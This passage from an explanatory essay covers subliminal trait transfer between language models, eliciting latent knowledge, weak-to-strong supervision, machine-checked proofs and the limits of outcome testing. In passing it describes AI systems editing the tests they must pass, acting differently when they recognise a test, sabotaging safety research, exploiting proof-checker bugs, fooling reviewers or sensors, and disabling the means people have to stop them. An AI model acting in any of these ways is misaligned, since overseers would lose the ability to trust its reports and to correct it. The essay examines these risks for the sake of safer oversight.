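Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains part of this. Suppose that the teacher and student start with identical adjustable numbers and that acquiring the trait changes the teacher's by a small amount, Δ. Let J be a table of how much each output would change if each adjustable number rose slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J·Δ. One small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student by

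step = α · Jᵀ · J · Δ

where α sets the step size and Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. Multiplying the student's change by the teacher's, number by number, and adding up the results shows whether the two point in the same general direction:

Δ · step = α · |J·Δ|²

The right-hand side contains a square, so it cannot be negative. The student's first step therefore never moves it away from the teacher's change, whatever the training data are about. If the outputs reflect that change at all, the step moves the student partly towards it.

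In a simple example, a model's output is the sum of two adjustable numbers. Giving the teacher a trait raised the first number by 3 and lowered the second by 1, so its output rose by 2. A student that starts with the same numbers is trained only on the teacher's output, and matches it by raising both numbers by 1. Multiplying the two models' changes to each number and adding the products gives 3 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 2. Because this is positive, the student has moved partly in the teacher's direction, although the output didn't reveal which number had changed. In a model with a different starting point, the output would depend on the numbers differently, and the result might not be positive.

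*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that the theorem guarantees only the first training step, near the shared starting point, and not the many steps of real training. A teacher that has changed more gives a clearer signal at first, but beyond some point the student may recover a smaller share of the change. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) studied longer training in small networks that classify handwritten digits. The students learned from extra teacher outputs that did not represent any digit, and the paper presents evidence that later steps also stayed aligned with the teacher's trait. According to *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), the alignment weakens when there are few extra outputs, because they then reflect less of what changed in the teacher.

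### What the numbers carry

Several teams have since looked for the signal in the data. Zur and colleagues suggested that making a model more likely to write "owl" also makes it more likely to write certain numbers, and vice versa. Schrodi and colleagues found that traits still passed without those numbers. They traced the effect to a small share of positions where teachers with different traits would have written different digits. Leaving those positions out of training removed most of the effect.

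Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how the digits change the student. They recorded a model's internal values with the instruction "You love cats" and with a neutral one, and took the average difference. This difference is called a steering vector because adding it to the internal values pushes the model towards the trait. When they added the vector to a model that had no instruction about cats, its number sequences passed on the preference. The sequences passed on almost none of it when they kept the instruction but removed the vector. Training gave the student a closely matching vector, and undoing the student's change in that direction removed more than half of the trait.

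This account predicts which traits will pass. The team tried 16 animals on each of three models. For the four animals whose vector never produced a preference when added directly, the students did not acquire one from the numbers either. The account also fits the need for a shared starting model. OLMo's vector for a trait made that model worse at predicting the numbers that another model, Qwen, had written with the corresponding trait.

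### How fragile the effect is

The effect is much less dependable than the first results suggested. Cloud and colleagues found it consistently in OpenAI's models but only sometimes in models whose weights anyone can download. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied it in downloadable models and concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it comes from LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common training shortcut. LoRA leaves a model's original tables of numbers unchanged and trains a small addition to each. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a rank-8 addition has 64,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16 million in the table itself.

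The student picked up a preference for wolves most strongly at intermediate ranks. With the standard Qwen instruction, it named wolves in 9% of its answers before training, and in 1% after training at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the team trained all of the model's weights. Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning only with low-rank training.

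It also depended on the instruction before the conversation. The table shows how often students trained at rank 32 mentioned wolves when that instruction introduced the model as Qwen, introduced it as ChatGPT or was empty.

| Instruction in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested as ChatGPT | Tested with no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
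| None | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

The student trained as ChatGPT named wolves nearly every time under the ChatGPT instruction but almost never under the Qwen instruction, so a tester who used only the Qwen instruction could have missed the trait. This fragility makes the trait less likely to pass to a student, but also harder to detect when it does.

"Artifact" may be too strong a word for the phenomenon as a whole. The theorem doesn't depend on LoRA, and OpenAI does not disclose how it trains the models that customers adapt, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether the most consistent results have the same cause. But their work shows that a model trained on another's output won't necessarily acquire its traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared 30 traits and also found that the strength of the effect varied widely among them. Related traits tended to transfer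 together, so a developer who tests only for the trait the teacher was given could miss a related one.

Traits can also pass between models through scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had the student write its own answers while a second model, the judge, scored them. The student never trained on text from the judge but still picked up the judge's preference. The transfer stopped when they removed the differences between different judges' scores. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model than the student.

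### Looking in the model instead of the data

The owl preference may be detectable even though the attempts to find it failed. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports a way to identify an acquired trait by comparing the changes that LoRA training made to the student with directions that represent words in the original model. This method does not require the training data. The same paper describes work by Hu and colleagues, who recovered the trait by searching for an instruction that would explain the data. Both methods use a model to find a trait that people could not find by reading the numbers.

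Medical developers could face the same problem if they use one model to write practice reports or label scans and then train another on the results. If both come from the same foundation model, a bias might pass from the first to the second even if doctors had checked every report and found it correct. The experiments so far used chat models and small digit classifiers, and no one has observed this in a hospital. Starting the second model from a different foundation model would probably prevent most of this transfer. Checking against actual outcomes would still work, though supervisors of more capable systems may not have that option.

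## Supervising more capable systems when answers cannot be checked

In the medical cases, an overseer could sometimes accept a model's output without knowing which features it used. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. The overseer can compare the model's answers with what turns out to be true.
2. The comparison does not depend on the model.
3. The model will work under conditions like those of the test.
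4. The model does not adapt to the test.
5. Therefore, the overseer may rely on the model under those conditions, even if nobody can perceive what it responds to.

The Swedish trial of MRI after a flagged mammogram came close to meeting all four conditions. MRI scans and later diagnoses showed which flags were right, and the software could not influence either. The trial used machines from the same manufacturer as those that produced the training images, and a mammogram classifier cannot detect whether it is in a trial. REDMOD, the pancreas model, has difficulty meeting the first condition because doctors cannot reliably confirm its flags before a tumour appears.

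Newer AI systems do more than classify. A language model can advise a company, plan a project, or act as an agent, carrying out the work itself by running programs and sending messages. Each of the four conditions is harder to meet for these systems.

### From classifying to advising, planning and acting

A classifier's score does not affect whether a scan belongs to a future cancer patient, so the score can be compared with the outcome. Advice is harder to check because people see only the results of the option they chose. In the Swedish trial, random assignment solved this problem by showing what happened to similar women without a scan. But nobody can randomise a single decision, such as whether to release a particular AI system. The outcome may also arrive too late. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) point out in *TASTE* that research on reducing AI risks often involves forecasting what future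 systems will do.

A check is not independent if the system being judged can alter it. A mammogram classifier cannot alter an MRI scan, but a coding agent may be able to edit the tests its program has to pass. Using a second AI model as the judge does not guarantee independence, because different networks can learn the same hidden features. In the subliminal learning experiments, models also passed traits to other models with the same starting point through data that looked harmless.

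A hospital can keep conditions similar by restricting a classifier to one type of scanner. A planner is harder to restrict this way, because a useful plan often involves something new. A more capable system may also create situations that no earlier system could have produced, so the overseer has no past cases to test it on.

Adaptation can happen without intent to deceive. Suppose a planner generates 10,000 plans, 100 of them good, and keeps those that a reviewer would approve. The reviewer approves all the good plans and rejects 99% of the 9,900 bad ones. The remaining 99 bad plans look good, so about half of the approved plans are bad. If the task is harder and only ten plans are good, more than nine in ten approved plans are bad. The same arithmetic applies to tests for rare diseases, except that the planner can make the problem worse by searching longer. Training a model to win a reviewer's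 approval has a similar effect, because it reinforces any output that looks good.

A capable model might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers it an especially hard scientific problem to find out what a model would do when it has the opportunity to misbehave. The institute tested four leading models as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). This is somewhat reassuring, but such tests can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model sabotaged one task in 1,000, a test with 300 tasks would contain no sabotage about three times in four, even if the model could not tell the test from real work.

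### Asking the model what it knows

An overseer who cannot check an answer could try asking the model whether something is wrong. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, Alignment Research Center, 2021) explains why it may be hard to train a model to answer such questions honestly.

The SmartVault is a hypothetical building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI system runs the machinery. Its predictor uses the camera's view so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose video looks good to them. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and people would approve it because the predicted video would still show a diamond on its pedestal.

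The predictor must somehow represent the tampering to predict that video correctly. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. A developer could try to extract it by adding a second output to the network, called the reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The developer would train the reporter on simple cases, in which a weaker AI runs the vault and people can tell what happened.

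Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's information about the vault into an answer. A "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that answer.

| What happens | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
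| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a fake that nobody can recognise | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

In the simple cases, both reporters give the same answers and therefore have the same loss, so training on these cases does not favor the direct translator, however many labels are added. Adding cases like the one with the fake would favor the human simulator, because people would label them wrongly and the simulator would fit those labels better.

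Developers of medical models can avoid copying radiologists' mistakes by training on later diagnoses. Christiano and colleagues look for a similar solution for the vault. They consider having a person plan the tampering and then label the video, since that person knows what happened even if an observer would be fooled. A reporter that simulated an ordinary observer would then get some labels wrong, but one that simulated a more thorough person, who checks for every method of tampering a human could think of, could still fit all the labels. This second reporter would fail only when the tampering relied on something no human knows. The example they give is a fact about transistors that lets an attacker corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless, so people could see every action in the plan and still not perceive what made it dangerous.

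AI assistants could teach people more before they label the videos, much as grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's games. But learning to predict may take much less computation than learning to explain. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. If the second model takes far more computation to train, a developer with a fixed budget will end up with predictions that no one understands.

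They also consider installing more cameras and sensors, the equivalent of using a second instrument in medicine. They think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because a powerful system might find plans that fool all the sensors at once.

All these objections concern the worst case. The researchers reject a training method as soon as they can describe one plausible situation in which the model would give a clearly false answer despite having the right information. To describe these situations, they assume that the predictor and the human both reason with a tidy network of causes and effects. A critic could call this much tidier than real models, but the researchers argue that a method that works for messy models ought to work for tidy ones too.

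The worst case may never arise. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, because translating information the predictor already has may be the most natural way to answer. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* also acknowledges that such situations might not come up in practice. The argument therefore shows that correct answers to questions people can check are not enough to prove honesty on the rest, but it does not show that models will give false answers.

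### Training a strong model with a weak supervisor

Whether a capable model copies its supervisor's mistakes is partly an empirical question. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied it at OpenAI by putting a small model in the place of the human supervisor:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels. This was the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labelled new examples, with some mistakes, and the team trained a much larger model on those labels. This was the student.
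3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to find out how well it could do. Its performance was the ceiling.

They then measured how much of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling the student had closed:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model. It would have recovered none of the gap if it had matched its supervisor at 60%.

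| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | About half when GPT-4 learned from a model at the level of GPT-2 |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but over 40% in some cases when the two models were closer in size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, which is encouraging. But the result was weakest for predicting people's preferences, the task closest to oversight. Developers train reward models to do this task, then use them to score a chatbot's answers during its training. On chess puzzles, larger students with the same supervisor recovered a smaller share of the gap.

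When the student was much larger than the supervisor, the student's accuracy often peaked early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors. Stopping training at that peak would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap for preferences and 15 more for language questions. But the researchers needed the correct labels to find the peak, and the overseer of a superhuman system would not have them.

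Another experiment rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when these contradicted the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the share of the performance gap recovered on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method did not help in every case, and a student that had learned a shortcut could be confidently wrong.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why supervising superhuman models may be harder than their experiments suggest. First, their student models had already learned from text written by people, which may have made human-level answers to these questions easy to elicit. There would be no such examples of superhuman knowledge. Second, future models will probably represent human beliefs very well, so they would learn to simulate a human more easily than these students could learn to imitate a small model.

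GPT-4 is long out of date, and later research has focused on when the method works. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on the student's errors. The supervisor must be accurate and well calibrated, and training must not run too long. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. An overseer without the correct answers would struggle to confirm those assumptions.

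Two theoretical papers from May 2026 support the idea that a weak supervisor mainly brings out what the strong model has already learned. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* assumes that the strong model learned something about the tasks beforehand, and analyses how weak labels draw out the relevant features. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves in a simplified setting that weak-to-strong generalization needs this earlier training. Its experiments with language models mostly concern reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, so they provide little evidence about mathematics or programming.

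*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports that improvements in reward models can also fail to carry over when people's preferences change. Chest X-ray models had a similar problem when used at a new hospital. The hospital can collect outcomes at the new site, but an overseer who needs a weak supervisor may have no correct answers to collect.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers the clearest example of people accepting work that nobody has read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months.

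The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) The communities had confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement in Mathlib really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people reported.
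3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly the one stated in Mathlib. Two independent programs compared them.
4. Every step of the proof is valid. Several separately written checkers confirmed this.

One of those checkers needed less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Understanding the proof takes much longer. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* provides a 265-page draft guide written with the help of AI. It reduces the main step to thirteen simpler claims, proves none of them outright, and refers readers to the Lean code for the rest.

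The proof meets all four conditions in the argument from the medical cases. The answer is available within hours, and the checkers do not depend on Claude. A valid proof also stays valid everywhere, unlike a classifier, which may become less accurate on images from a new scanner.

AI models have become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a worry that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof, though Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless asked to. To remove the risk, he built a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. This checker was among those that accepted Alpöge's proof. The communities also ran the checks on an exported copy that could not execute malicious code.

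People still have to make sure the computer has checked the right claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives an example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake would make a proof impossible, and somebody would notice. A mistake that made a statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because the proof would pass every check.

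Such mismatches are hard to spot when a statement depends on many definitions. The same post describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily have assumed it did.

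For other kinds of work, the main obstacle is writing the formal statement. An engineer can state formally that a program never writes outside its own memory, but nobody knows how to do the same for the claim that a business plan is wise or that an AI system is safe to release.

### Work that only experts can judge

Baig and colleagues tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, a task where no computer can check the answer. AI safety researchers scored model-written proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, researchers in different pairs agreed on the better of two proposals an estimated 53% of the time. Afterwards, agreement was 68% when the team counted only judgements the researchers felt strongly confident about. Keeping only comparisons in which the proposals' scores differed by at least two points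 on a five-point scale raised agreement to 77% and left 92 comparisons for the final test.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. With so few comparisons, the uncertainty is about ten points either way, so this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The model matched their preferences 69% of the time on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions.

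The 77% measures agreement between people, which is not the same as being right. Suppose each researcher picks the better proposal with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. Two researchers then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.77

This gives a value of about 0.87 for a. A perfect judge would therefore match the labels only 87% of the time, while a model that predicted the researchers' opinions, including their mistakes, could score 100%. Training a model to score higher on this test would reward the human simulator over the direct translator. If the researchers shared a misconception, they could agree more often while being right less often, and no one could tell from the score.

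Baig and colleagues accept that human judgement has to be the standard here. The test is still useful, because a model that cannot match experts even when the experts agree with each other is unlikely to be a dependable judge of their field. But the test could not identify a model that was better than the experts.

### When the model and the overseer disagree

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 of the 50 final answers right. At first the team thought it had made several more mistakes, but when they went back to the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in every one of these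 cases.

How an overseer should interpret a disagreement with the model depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose an overseer answers about 95% of 1,000 questions correctly, and the overseer's mistakes are independent of the model's.

| Model's accuracy | Overseer right, model wrong | Model right, overseer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 285 questions | 35 questions |
| 98% | 19 questions | 49 questions |

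An overseer who trusted their own answer would usually be right with the weaker model, but with the stronger model they would usually replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The overseer cannot tell which row applies without another way to find out who is right.

Deferring to the model whenever it disagrees is not safe either. Without web access, Astra failed three more problems and wrongly declared two of them impossible to solve. An overseer who took those claims as evidence that the problems were flawed would have thrown out two good ones.

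In physics, the experts could settle a disagreement by redoing the calculation. But a recheck that starts only when the answers differ will miss errors that the expert and the model share. Such errors are possible because some experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems. The team also graded only final answers. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics test, warns that numerical agreement alone does not make an argument valid, which matters if physicists want to reuse the model's method as well as its answer.

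Researchers who disagree about a safety proposal cannot settle the question by redoing a calculation. The researchers in the *TASTE* study could only discuss their disagreements. Discussion can correct a misreading, but it cannot show which project would have worked.

### Whether testing outcomes is enough

Outcome tests can arguably suffice for much of what AI systems do. People can check whether a program runs or whether a forecast about next month comes true, and a company can compare thousands of customer-service answers with what customers did next. For such work, the overseer can test outcomes as the Swedish trial did, and this evidence is stronger than an explanation that nobody can confirm. An overseer can also design the work around what is testable, for example by requiring a formal proof with critical software, or by letting an agent take only steps that people can undo. London's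 argument about drugs also applies here, because people who refused everything they could not explain would give up a great deal that works.

The case weakens when errors are rare. If a system completes n independent tasks without a failure, its true failure rate p could still be as high as the value that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is roughly 3/n. (This is the upper limit of a 95% confidence range.) After 300,000 tasks without a failure, the rate could still be one in 100,000. A system that performs a million tasks a year could then fail ten times a year. That may be acceptable if each failure costs a customer a refund, but not if one failure could shut down a power grid.

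When outcomes take years to appear, developers may replace a model before anyone knows whether its predictions were right. By the time a hospital can check a five-year forecast of breast cancer, it may be using a newer version of the model that relies on different hidden features.

Outcome tests work worst for irreversible errors, because the test itself can cause the harm. If a medical AI wrongly flags a woman, she has an unnecessary scan and goes home. But if an AI agent disables the system that would have let people stop it, the overseer learns that the agent was unreliable too late to act on the result. Simulations can avoid this harm, but they help only to the extent that the agent behaves in them as it would outside.

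Christiano and colleagues focus on the worst case because they fear that a method that works for human-level systems could fail soon after systems pass that level, with little warning and little time to develop another. A defender of outcome testing can reply that nobody has yet found a method that works in the worst case, and that waiting for one would mean rejecting systems whose mistakes people can detect and repair. That reply is convincing for a coding assistant whose changes someone can reverse, but much less so for an agent with lasting control over money, infrastructure or the training of its successors, because the overseer may not be able to correct it after a mistake.
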